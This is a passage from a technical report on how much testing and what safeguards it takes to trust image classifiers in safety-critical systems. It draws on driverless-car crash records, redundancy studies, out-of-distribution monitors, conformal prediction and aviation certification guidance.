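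Screening with AI support missed 19.5% of cancers, while the usual method missed 26.2%. For every 1,000 women with cancer, AI support would find about 67 more cancers. A 19.5% miss rate would be unacceptable by the standards of aviation, but a hospital that rejected AI support for failing to meet an absolute limit would be choosing the method that missed more cancers.

The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it does not show that a classifier could do the job alone. The benefit to the women's health is also less certain. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common with AI support, but this difference was not statistically significant.

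Matching the average human error rate is not always enough. Stadelmann and colleagues point out that AI systems make different mistakes from people, so a classifier with the same error rate as a human lookout may fail in cases that any lookout would get right. Other people will not expect or plan for these failures. Lohn notes that human operators differ from one another, which gives some protection against all of them failing in the same way. But a thousand drones that run the same network could all mislabel the same object on the same day.

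Absolute limits depend partly on past performance. The limit for Concorde came from the accident rate of its time, and it is strict because flying was already fairly safe. A limit derived in the same way for breast screening would be far looser, because two radiologists miss about a quarter of cancers.

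## How much testing would show that a classifier is reliable enough?

Setting a limit on failures is easier than showing that a classifier meets it. A tester can run the classifier on many images and count its errors, but if the limit is one error in millions of images, a good classifier will probably make no errors in a test of ordinary size. The tester then has to work out how much an error-free result proves.

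### The rule of three

Suppose a classifier mislabels a share p of the images from some source, and a tester draws n of them independently. The chance that it labels them all correctly is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers who see no errors rule out any p that would have made this result less than 5% likely. The largest p that remains is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

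p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on a classifier's error rate after a test with no errors is about three divided by the number of images. After 300 images without an error, the limit is about 1%. Even a perfect score on the 50,000 images that researchers normally use to test ImageNet networks would leave a limit of 6 in 100,000. At that error rate, a classifier processing ten images a second would make about two errors an hour.

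The limit means that a classifier with a higher error rate would pass the test less than one time in 20, not that this classifier has a 95% chance of being good enough. A single error raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so developers who want to be fairly sure of passing need a classifier with an error rate far below the limit. A classifier with a tenth of the permitted error rate would still make at least one error in about 26% of such tests.

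The same reasoning works for time. If a machine runs for T hours without failing, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is 3/T per hour.

| Tolerable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with one machine | Time with 1,000 machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 1 per 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| 1 per 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
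| 1 per billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

At ten images a second, the top row corresponds to the previous section's limit of about 3 errors in 100 million images. Testing whether a classifier meets that limit takes about 100 million independent images. A camera records that many images in four months, but successive frames are nearly identical. If it takes ten seconds for the view to change enough to give an independent image, the camera needs 32 years.

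Someone also has to supply the correct labels. At two seconds an image, labelling 100 million images would take one person about 27 years of full-time work. People mislabel some images, so with a classifier this good, most of the apparent errors would probably be labelling mistakes.

Software engineers faced this problem long before deep networks. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114,155 years to appear. They also asked whether developers could save time by fixing each bug as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six programs, they estimated that just finding the last bug that had to be fixed would take between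 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that progress slows down because common faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare. In one command and control system, the total running time grew about twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. They also cite a study of large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

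### Ways to need less testing

Testers can reduce these numbers by bringing in other information, but each method depends on an assumption that the test itself does not check.

**Prior evidence.** A Bayesian calculation combines test results with what people believed beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this. In its simplest form, a system that has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours with probability

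(b + t₀) / (b + t₀ + t),

where b measures the strength of the prior belief. It works like a number of failure-free hours credited to the system before the test begins. With b = 0, someone who has watched 1,000 failure-free hours should expect an even chance of another 1,000. To reach an even chance of lasting a million hours after the same test, they would have to start with b = 999,000. Nearly all of the assurance would then come from the prior belief.

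Such a strong belief needs good evidence, and a developer's track record rarely provides it. If a method has met its target in all of n earlier projects, and we knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is a 1-in-12 chance that the next product will fall short. This calculation assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity. The problem is probably worse for networks, because retraining can change every parameter.

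A simulator can generate street scenes faster than cars can film them, and it can label them correctly because it placed every object. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test took a tenth of a second, a system that receives one input a day could reach their reliability target in 1.3 years, but one that receives ten a second would need more than a million years. Developers can now spread the tests over thousands of computers, so computing time is less of an obstacle than it was in 1993.

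The harder problem is making simulated scenes match real ones, both in what they contain and in how often each thing occurs. Suppose one real hour in 10,000 includes something the simulator never generates. The classifier might fail every time that thing appears, so simulation alone cannot support a claim of fewer than one failure per 10,000 hours.

A tester can measure rare failures with fewer images by deliberately choosing difficult ones and then correcting for how often they occur. Suppose fog appears in one image in 1,000, and the classifier makes errors only in fog. If it labels 10,000 foggy images correctly, its error rate in fog is at most about 3 in 10,000, so its overall error rate is at most about 3 in 10 million. A test on randomly chosen images would need 10 million of them to show this. This shortcut works only if the tester knows how common fog is and the classifier makes no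 errors in clear weather.

When nobody knows which conditions are difficult, the classifier's scores can guide the search. The tester starts with random images and keeps the tenth in which the correct label has the smallest lead. They then make random variations of those images, keep the worst tenth again, and repeat. If it takes six rounds to reach the errors, their estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or one in a million, and the tester may have needed only thousands of images. A 2019 method by Webb and colleagues works roughly this way. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes it as especially useful when errors are very rare. But it can miss an isolated error region if the correct label keeps a large lead right up to the edge of that region.

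### Testing against an opponent

All these calculations assume that the next image is drawn at random from the same source as the test images, but an attacker chooses the image. The rule of three gives an upper bound on the share of images that cause errors, and an attacker needs to find only one of them. Testing with random changes to images rarely reveals the errors that an attacker can cause with deliberately designed changes.

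PRBench compares the two kinds of test on 229 networks. The table shows three ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. The random test shifted each pixel value by a random amount of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, close to the usual limit of 8/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Random changes that left the label correct | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
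| On pictures with random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | about 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

The second and third networks differ greatly under attack, where one fails on nearly every picture and the other still classifies almost half correctly. A tester who tried only random changes would think they were almost equally robust. More random tests would measure the small difference between 99.12% and 99.63% more precisely, but would not reveal the large difference under attack.

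Zhang and colleagues argue that the random measure is often more practical than the worst case, since many users only need the risk to stay below some threshold. That is reasonable when nobody is searching for errors, but adversarial training may not be worthwhile then. The random measure counts only pictures that the network labelled correctly before the change. Multiplying it by clean accuracy suggests that the ordinary network is right on about 93% of all slightly noisy pictures, and the adversarially trained one on about 84%. With random changes of up to 0.12, the adversarially trained network does better, at about 80% compared with 45% for the ordinary one.

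### When the images in use are different

Even without an opponent, a test result applies only to images from the same source as the test images. Lohn points out that developers usually set aside part of one collection for testing and train on the rest, so the test images resemble the training images more closely than the images in use will. The rule of three does not account for this difference, called distribution shift, however many images the tester uses.

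In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target-recognition program. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program performed well in perfect conditions. Its data came from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. When the Air Force gave it data from another sensor, which looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right only about 25% of the time, yet its confidence was about 90%.

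Simpson blamed the training data, which covered one sensor, one viewing angle and one missile at a time. The program may therefore have learned features that are useful only in that view. Because all three conditions changed at once, we can't tell from the test which mattered most. Simpson also gave only approximate figures and did not report the number of images, so the figures are better evidence that such a collapse can happen than of how often it does.

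A small amount of unfamiliar data can greatly increase a very low error rate. Suppose only one image in 100 came from the new angle, and the program was wrong on 75% of those. Its overall error rate would be at least 0.75%, or 250,000 times the limit of 3 in 100 million. A test with only slanted views could not have detected these errors.

The fix is to collect pictures from more angles. Developers of driverless cars can do this for pedestrians and streetlights, but armies have few chances to photograph Chinese or Russian missiles from every side. Some researchers make artificial training pictures instead, but it is again unclear how closely these match real ones.

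Lohn found that accuracy falls only gradually as images become less like those in training, sometimes at a rate comparable to people's. This is compatible with the collapse in the Air Force test, where the change was large. But a gradual decline can be harder to notice. The US National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) mentions slowly changing landscapes, dirt that builds up on sensors and updates to a sensor's software. It also warns that networks cannot reliably detect unfamiliar data, which matters for the monitors in the next section.

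### Driverless cars

Driverless cars probably provide the largest public record of machines that have to recognise what is around them. Road crashes in the United States killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles driven in 2013. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that their death rate is no higher. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph.

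If deaths do occur, researchers would need to observe about 96 of them to estimate the death rate to within 20%. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so a few million miles without one would show that the injury rate is no higher than for human drivers.

In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) disagreed and calculated that a few million miles are typically enough, even for fatal crashes. By the rule of three, 5 million miles without a death would still be consistent with a rate of up to 60 deaths per 100 million miles. Young must therefore have used a different criterion from Kalra and Paddock. Even Young's method required 1.9 billion miles in Sweden, where fatal crashes are very rare.

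Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Its figures also imply about three crashes with serious injuries or deaths, while human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot plausibly explain differences this large.

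The record is much weaker on deaths alone. At the average US rate, human drivers covering the same distance would have been involved in crashes causing about three deaths. Even if nobody had died in a crash involving a Waymo car, the distance driven would be just short of the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed.

Comparing the cars with people also requires some judgement. Many human drivers never report minor injury crashes to the police, so Waymo assumes that 32% are missing from the records and raises the human crash rate to match. Without that adjustment, the reduction would still be about 74%. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers. They argue that the comparison mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking.

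An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, supports the general result. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) reports that, compared with human drivers, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people normally report to the police. The study covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. But Jacobs, in *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, notes that the cars tended to use slower streets. Half of their crashes were on roads with limits under 25 mph, compared with 8% for human drivers, and low speeds make crashes less severe.

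In November 2026 California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that three of the cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November. In a separate incident, one tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The state called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was hurt and nothing was hit.

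The crash record is consistent with the ban. Waymo compares its cars with people driving on ordinary streets, excluding freeways, so the 82% does not show how safe the cars are on a freeway. A car that enters a closure without hitting anything also isn't counted as an injury crash, although it could have killed a road worker. According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that such totals can understate unusual cases.

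The incident on Route 101 also shows why driving a thousand cars does not provide a thousand independent tests. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, probably because they ran the same software. A fleet can drive millions of miles without meeting a closure of that type, and then fail repeatedly when it meets one.

Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that it is hard to draw firm conclusions from the mileage because Waymo keeps changing its cars and software. This is less of a problem for judging injuries than deaths. Waymo's latest report added about 50 million miles to the one before, according to Infobae. Human drivers would have had nearly 190 injury crashes over that distance, enough to judge a recent version of the software, but only about 0.5 deaths. Changes also do not always fix the problem. Waymo had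 already paused its freeway service in May after similar incidents, made corrections and restarted it from late July, but its cars kept entering construction zones.

These mileage results are for whole systems, so they don't give an error rate for any classifier inside the car. Waymo's cars combine cameras with radar and laser scanners, and remote staff can help when a car has a problem. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that in earlier incidents the software either failed to recognise a construction zone or prioritised avoiding other hazards. Only the failure to recognise the zone could be a classifier's error. Many of a classifier's mistakes also never lead to a crash.

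## Can a system be more reliable than its classifier?

JASON proposed treating a network as one part of a larger system whose other parts supervise it. Those parts could be more networks, different sensors, simple rules, a monitor that triggers a safe fallback, or a person.

### Three channels and one common cause

Suppose a car has three channels, each with its own camera and classifier, and each misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The car brakes if any channel reports a pedestrian. If the misses are independent, all three channels miss the same pedestrian with a probability of

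0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = one in a billion.

Now suppose that 1% of each channel's misses have a common cause, such as low sun, that affects all three at once. The car then misses at least

0.01 × 0.001 = one in 100,000

pedestrians, 10,000 times as many as before. More channels of the same kind would not lower this figure, because the sun would affect them too.

Braking whenever any channel reports a pedestrian also adds false alarms. If each channel raises a false alarm on 1% of images, the system does so on nearly 3%. A majority vote would cut this to about 0.03%, but two channels' misses would then be enough to make the system miss a pedestrian. Even if the channels' misses were independent, this would happen about three times in a million.

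Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, give a formula for two channels that each fail with a small probability p. If ρ is the correlation between their failures, both fail with a probability of about

ρp + p².

When p is much smaller than ρ, the second term hardly matters, and the second channel cuts the failure rate by a factor of only 1/ρ. A correlation of 0.01 therefore limits the gain to a factor of 100.

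Independent channels would also make testing far easier. In Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable case, showing directly that a car's perception is safer than a human driver would take 1.5 trillion labelled images. Two independent channels would need about 52 million, but a correlation of 0.01 between them would raise this to about 37 billion. Proving that the correlation is low enough would take roughly as many images as the direct test.

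### Do networks fail on the same images?

Gottschalk and colleagues measured correlations far above 0.01. They trained pairs of small networks on handwritten letters and on CIFAR-10. When both networks in a pair trained on the same pictures, their errors had a correlation of 0.71 to 0.74, and giving them different designs barely changed it. Training them on separate pictures lowered the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66.

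The correlation was highest where the networks were most confident. For the eighth of the images with the most confident predictions, it was 0.99 or 1.0, compared with 0.23 to 0.45 for the least confident eighth. Some of the shared confident errors may be mislabelled test images, on which two good networks would both be counted wrong. Still, a second network of the same kind seems least useful against confident errors. The team also tried penalising networks for making the same mistakes. A heavy penalty brought the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%.

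Larger networks show the same pattern. Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021), in *Trivial or impossible*, trained 13 ImageNet networks that differed in design, training settings or random starting point. The networks averaged 69% accuracy, and all 13 failed on 14.3% of the images. If their errors had been independent and all images equally hard, they would have all failed on only about one image in 4 million.

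The team then compared 11 networks chosen to be as different as possible, including CLIP and an adversarially trained network. On 11.5% of the images, at least ten of the 11 were wrong. Mislabelled test images explained only a small part of these shared errors. After the team removed the images that nearly all the networks got right or nearly all got wrong, many pairs of networks made almost independent errors on the rest. A second network can therefore help with moderately difficult images, but not with the hardest ones.

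Training two networks on different data may reduce their shared errors more than giving them different designs. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) compared a network trained on ImageNet with one of the same design trained on a version of ImageNet with altered textures. These two networks generally shared fewer errors than two networks of different designs that had both trained on ordinary ImageNet.

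Voting among vision-language models has the same problem. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) combined 17 models from eight families and estimated that they were equivalent to fewer than three independent voters on one set of questions about pictures. A weighted vote was right 86.7% of the time, barely above the best single model's 86.3%. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the majority was wrong.

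More accurate models may not stop classifiers from making the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate language models agree more often on the same wrong answer, but that result is mostly about text and may not carry over to image classifiers. Attacks that transfer between networks, described earlier, can also make several classifiers fail together, and an opponent can create them on purpose.

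### Different sensors and simple checks

Separate sensors should have fewer failures in common, since darkness affects a camera but not radar. Gottschalk and colleagues imitated separate sensors by showing five networks the same three-dimensional digit from five angles. The average correlation fell to about 0.25. Each network classified 70% to 82% of the digits correctly, and at least one was right on 97%. All five failed on the remaining 3%, whereas independent networks with the same accuracy would all have failed on about 0.09%. Real sensors differ more than five views of a digit do, so they may do better. RAND also favoured combining sensors, but did not test a combined system.

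A system can also check a network's output against facts recorded in advance. In *The Importance of a System-Level Approach when Bringing in New Technologies*, Forsberg, Forsberg and Lindén describe a landing aid that finds runway lights and markings in fog. One network detects lights, mostly from a sensor that amplifies faint light, and the other detects surfaces and markings, mostly from infrared. The system then compares the position of each object with a database of that runway's lights and markings. It would mislead the pilot only if a network made an error and the database was also wrong. The team has not built the system, so this claim rests on its design rather than on tests. The method also requires objects that stay in place, so nobody can compile such a database for pedestrians or enemy trucks.

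When there is no map of the objects, designers can still use simple physics. A truck is a few metres long and cannot move 500 metres between two video frames. According to Unmanned Systems Technology, the software company Sightline Intelligence builds rules about size, motion and persistence over time into recognition systems for defence. A painted outline of a bomber could pass all these checks, because it is the right size and, like a parked aircraft, does not move. Badly designed rules can cause harm, as when Uber's software discarded a pedestrian's past positions each time it changed her label.

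### Declining to answer

A classifier can also decline to label an image when its confidence is low. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) traces the best rule for when to decline back to Chow's work in 1970. Suppose a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and a refusal carries a penalty of c. The average penalty for answering is the probability of being wrong, so the classifier should refuse whenever that probability is above c. If the penalty for a refusal is a twentieth of the penalty for an error, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 95% likely to be right.

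*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) applied a rule of this kind to a CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 92.92%. The paper used 1,000 separate labelled pictures to choose a threshold that, with 95% confidence, would keep the error rate on answered pictures below 5%. The network then answered 84.8% of the test pictures and got 2.05% of those wrong. About a quarter of its original errors remained, because it had made them with high confidence. Nearly two-thirds of the answers it withheld would have been right.

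The guarantee holds only if new pictures come from the same source as the 1,000 labelled ones. Stricter limits also need far more labelled pictures. By the rule of three, it takes about 3 million answers without an error to show that the error rate on answered pictures is below one in a million.

Giving no answer is not always safe. In the landing aid that Forsberg and colleagues describe, finding no lights or markings at the first decision point is a minor failure, because the pilot can climb away and try again. They rate losing them in the last 100 feet as hazardous.

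**Conformal prediction** returns a set of labels instead of one, and guarantees that the set contains the correct label at least a chosen fraction of the time. Suppose we choose 90% and have 999 labelled pictures that the network did not train on.

1. For each picture, subtract the network's score for the correct label from 1. A large result means that the network did badly.
2. Sort the results and take the 900th smallest as the threshold.
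3. For a new picture, return every label for which 1 minus the score is no larger than the threshold.

If the new picture comes from the same source as the others, its result is equally likely to fall anywhere among the 1,000. It therefore has at least a 90% probability of being one of the 900 smallest, in which case the set contains the correct label. This works for any network, although a bad one will produce large sets.

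The 90% guarantee is an average. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, give the example of a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. The method could succeed for 92% of white patients and only 62% of black patients and still meet the guarantee. When they tested it on skin photographs, it succeeded more often than promised for ordinary moles but less often for melanoma, a dangerous cancer. They also warn against trusting a set because it has only one label, since the guarantee does not cover such sets separately.

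A guarantee for each individual picture would be much more useful, but *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that no practical method can provide one without further assumptions. If no picture recurs exactly, a method with a 90% guarantee for every picture must include each label, right or wrong, with a probability of at least 90%. For ImageNet's thousand categories, its sets would contain at least 900 labels on average.

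The average guarantee can also fail when the pictures change. Sharma and Dutta (2026), in *Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?*, set thresholds for CLIP and two similar models on ImageNet photographs, then tested them on sketches. The prediction sets contained the correct label about 86% of the time, not far below the 90% target. But for 10% to 12% of the categories the figure was below 70%, and for the worst category it was zero. Raising CLIP's target to 99.9% lifted the figure for its worst category only to 31%, and the sets then averaged 453 labels. None of their measurements on the photographs predicted well which categories would fail.

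### Monitors for unfamiliar images

A runtime monitor is meant to detect images unlike those in training, so that the system can slow down, stop or call for help. Most monitors calculate a score from the classifier. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, describe two main kinds. One uses the classifier's output, often just its confidence, and treats low confidence as a sign of an unfamiliar image. The other uses features, the numbers the network computes just before its final layer. It measures how far an image's features are from the average features of each class in the training data, and flags the image if even the nearest class is far away.

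Researchers often compare monitors by setting each one's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar images, then counting how many unfamiliar images it accepts. The table gives results for a monitor that uses a vision-language model, from *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026).

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Unfamiliar images accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Handwritten digits | 0.0% |
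| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 37.3% |
| ImageNet | Textures | 18.2% |
| ImageNet | NINCO, photographs of similar but new objects | 60.9% |

The monitor works well when new images look completely different from familiar ones, but it accepts most new images that look similar. It also rejects 5% of familiar images, which at ten images a second would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

Li and colleagues argue that better scoring cannot fully solve the problem, because a classifier learns only what it needs to tell its own classes apart. They trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training did not require it to distinguish dogs from cats, so their features overlapped heavily. A monitor based on feature distance ranked a cat, aeroplane or truck as more familiar than a dog only 53.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A monitor based on confidence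 also fails if the network confidently labels the dog "cat".

A separate program was trained on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, an advantage that no real monitor has, but it still could not fully separate the two in the harder sets. The features lacked the necessary information, so no monitor that uses only those features could have fully separated them either.

Whether a monitor can learn to detect unfamiliar inputs depends, in theory, on how learning is defined. Fang, Li and Liu (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, proved that in some settings no method can learn to do this reliably, but they note that the conditions for these proofs may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that several of the negative results become positive under a weaker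 definition, which lets the number of examples needed vary from case to case. Neither result can be used to calculate how often a particular monitor will miss an unfamiliar input, such as a new kind of truck.

### People as a safeguard

A human reviewer is another redundant channel, so the same arithmetic applies. At the failure rates that HSE assumes for operators, a reviewer could reduce a classifier's errors by a factor of 10, or at best 100, provided that people and the classifier do not tend to misclassify the same images.

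People can sometimes tell which images networks will get wrong. Meding and colleagues showed people pairs of images, one that networks always labelled correctly and one that they always got wrong. People picked out the difficult image 81% of the time. A reviewer may therefore be able to tell which answers need a second look, but some of the images that networks get wrong probably look difficult to people too.

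Reviewers also cannot correct errors they never see. In the earlier missile-launcher example, an analyst who checks every alarm can reject the 1,000 false ones, but will not find the launcher the classifier missed.

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it properly. A reliable classifier gives a reviewer little reason to stay alert. If it is right 99.9% of the time, a reviewer who approves all 500 answers they see in a day will make no mistakes on most days. The Uber car in the 2018 crash had a safety driver, but investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, though one crash cannot show how common such lapses are. The Swedish breast-screening trial is more encouraging, but it does not show how often radiologists caught the AI's mistakes. A developer could measure how often reviewers catch mistakes by mixing known errors into their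 work.

Some reviewers cannot check the answer. Forsberg and colleagues considered the case where their landing aid matched an object to the wrong light or marking on the runway. The pilot, unable to see through the fog, would follow the guidance and might fly into the ground. They therefore rated this failure as catastrophic and gave no credit for the pilot's judgement. Even when a person can see the error, they may have too little time to act on it.

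### From an aircraft's safety target to a detector's miss rate

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works through a case where time is short. An aircraft on the ground has a camera and a network that looks for "No Entry" signs. If the network finds one, the system warns the pilot, who is already supposed to be watching for signs. The system could also brake automatically, but Pai considers only the warning.

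The aircraft moves at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 metres a second, and the system must detect the sign from no more than 85 metres away. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react, during which the aircraft covers 46 metres, and braking takes another 20 metres. That leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to detect the sign, which is far too little time for anyone to review the images first.

Pai starts from the harm that a missing warning could do and works down to the network:

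1. The pilot is the main safeguard, so a missing warning is a minor failure, with a limit of one per 1,000 flight hours.
2. The network gets only part of this allowance, because other components can fail too. With an average of two signs per four-hour flight, it may miss at most one sign in 5,000.
3. The system examines 12 images of each sign and confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least six. It therefore misses the sign if the network fails on seven or more.
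4. If the network misses the sign in a share p of images, independently each time, the chance of seven or more misses is the sum of C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)^(12 − i) for i from 7 to 12, where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of 12. This stays within one in 5,000 as long as p is no more than about 12.4%.
5. Pai sets the requirement at 10% to leave a margin, and calculates that a test would need 26,393 independent images to measure the miss rate accurately enough.

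A system whose network misses the sign in one image out of ten would thus miss only one sign in 20,000. Current networks might well be that accurate, although Pai did not test one.

Nearly all of the improvement comes from assuming that the misses are independent. Under that assumption, the system could meet a limit 2,000 times stricter, one missed sign in 10 million, if the network cut its miss rate from 12.4% to about 4%. But the 12 images show the same sign over about a second, and Pai acknowledges that they are not independent. If dirt or glare caused 1% of the misses and lasted for all 12 images, the system would miss at least one sign in 1,000, five times the original limit. If every miss lasted for all 12 images, it would miss one sign in ten.

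Pai replies that the assumption serves only to set the requirements and developers must check them with realistic sequences of images. Testing whole sequences is essential because a network could meet the 10% requirement for single images and still miss far too many signs. The analysis leaves out false alarms, faulty cameras, objects that look like the sign and deliberate attacks.

Developers can avoid the assumption by counting missed signs instead of missed images. By the rule of three, 15,000 independent approaches without a missed sign would show that the system meets the limit of one in 5,000. This test is practical only because the pilot is also watching, so the limit can be loose. With no pilot and a limit of one in 10 million, the test would need 30 million approaches.

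## What evidence do regulators and armed forces ask for?

A developer who has measured how often a system fails must still persuade someone to approve it for service. A regulator approves passenger aircraft, and a senior official usually approves weapons. Both use methods developed when people wrote every line of the software.

### How ordinary software earns approval

Aircraft engineers begin with written requirements, divide them into smaller ones, write code to meet each one, and test it. Suppose one requirement is to warn the pilot if the wheels are still up below 500 feet. A reviewer can trace it to the lines of code that compare the altitude with 500, and from there to tests at 499, 500 and 501 feet. Reviewers can also trace code back to requirements, and engineers must remove or justify any code that serves none. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to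 certify AI for commercial aviation*, engineers also test how the software copes with equipment failures, invalid inputs and poor sensor data.

A classifier breaks this chain in the middle. It might be required to recognise runways in rain, but nobody can identify the parameters that do this, and any one parameter may affect the result for every image. *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE on the aviation standard they are writing together, attributes the problem to the way networks are made, in which a machine produces the detailed design and people cannot link it directly to what the aircraft needs.

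Code coverage, another standard check, measures how much of the code the tests have run. It is nearly useless for a network because the program runs almost every line to process a single image, so one test could give close to full coverage and prove very little.

Conventional methods still work for the code around the network and for the program that does its arithmetic. They can show that the computer carries out the network's calculations correctly, but not that those calculations will identify a runway. The US regulator, the FAA, acknowledged in its 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* that conventional methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a design, and that the industry lacks a method for assuring the safety of AI.

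### Learning assurance, step by step

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed a substitute called learning assurance. Its March 2024 guidance defines this as planned and systematic work to find and correct errors in the learning process, until there is enough confidence that the network performs as required and handles new data. Engineers usually draw software development as a V, with requirements down one side and tests up the other. *CoDANN II* (2021), which EASA wrote with Daedalean, a company that develops camera systems for aircraft, describes a W instead, because data and training need their own V.

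For a camera system that looks for runways, the developer first describes who will use it and the conditions in which the whole system must work, such as the airports, seasons and weather. They then describe the network's own conditions in more detail, including the brightness and contrast of the camera image and the blur caused by vibration. If the network performs badly in heavy rain, the developer may exclude it from the network's conditions, but the system must then detect heavy rain and respond safely without the network. EASA accepts that such limits are hard to monitor for images and suggests a detector for unfamiliar inputs, but these detectors often fail on unfamiliar images that resemble familiar ones.

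These conditions determine what data the developer needs. The images must cover the whole operating domain and represent it fairly, and the developer must be able to trace each one to its source. People must check the labels. The developer must also look for less obvious errors, such as training on images from a different camera than the one on the aircraft. For safety-related uses, the test set must not share any images with the sets used for training and for choosing settings. Ideally the test images are real, with artificial ones added for situations that are hard to photograph.

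Before training, the developer chooses the network's design, its loss function and the performance it must reach. They must also show that training is repeatable and record any later change that could affect the network's behaviour, such as shrinking it to fit the aircraft's computer. EASA does not accept networks that keep learning in flight at this stage, and the FAA wants separate methods for them.

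The developer then measures performance on the test set. If the result is disappointing and they retrain the network, they may need a new test set, because the old one has influenced the design. Reusing the old test set in this way inflated many published scores for certified training.

EASA also asks for a "generalisation bound", a limit on how much worse the network could be in use than in development. One formula in its guidance says that, with probability 1 − δ, the difference between the two error rates is less than

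√[(d × ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n],

where n is the number of training images and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern networks of that design can fit. Suppose d is 1 million, a modest figure for a network with millions of parameters. With a billion training images and δ = 0.05, the error rate in use could still be 8.7 percentage points higher than in training. Cutting that to 0.1 points would take about 17 trillion images. EASA concedes that such bounds are often too loose for large networks unless the developer has an unreasonable amount of data.

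The alternative is to use a large set of fresh test images. For a network that is already fixed, a standard bound is √[ln(1/δ)/(2n)], where n is now the number of test images. A million independent images give a margin of about 0.12 percentage points, whatever the size of the network. That is far better, but it is still 40,000 times the error rate of 3 in 100 million that corresponds to one failure per 1,000 hours, so the limits of testing apply again.

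The developer checks stability in two ways. They change some of the training images, or the random starting point, to see whether training still produces a similar network. They then add realistic disturbances, such as sensor noise, to the inputs and check that the output stays steady throughout the operating domain. They also check robustness to snow, fog, unfamiliar images and adversarial examples. EASA considers formal proofs promising here, but notes that they still cover only small regions.

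Once the network is running on the aircraft's computer, the developer measures its performance again. In service, the operator records data to check whether conditions have drifted from those in the training images and whether the safety margin is shrinking. The developer has to choose in advance which measurements would trigger an investigation.

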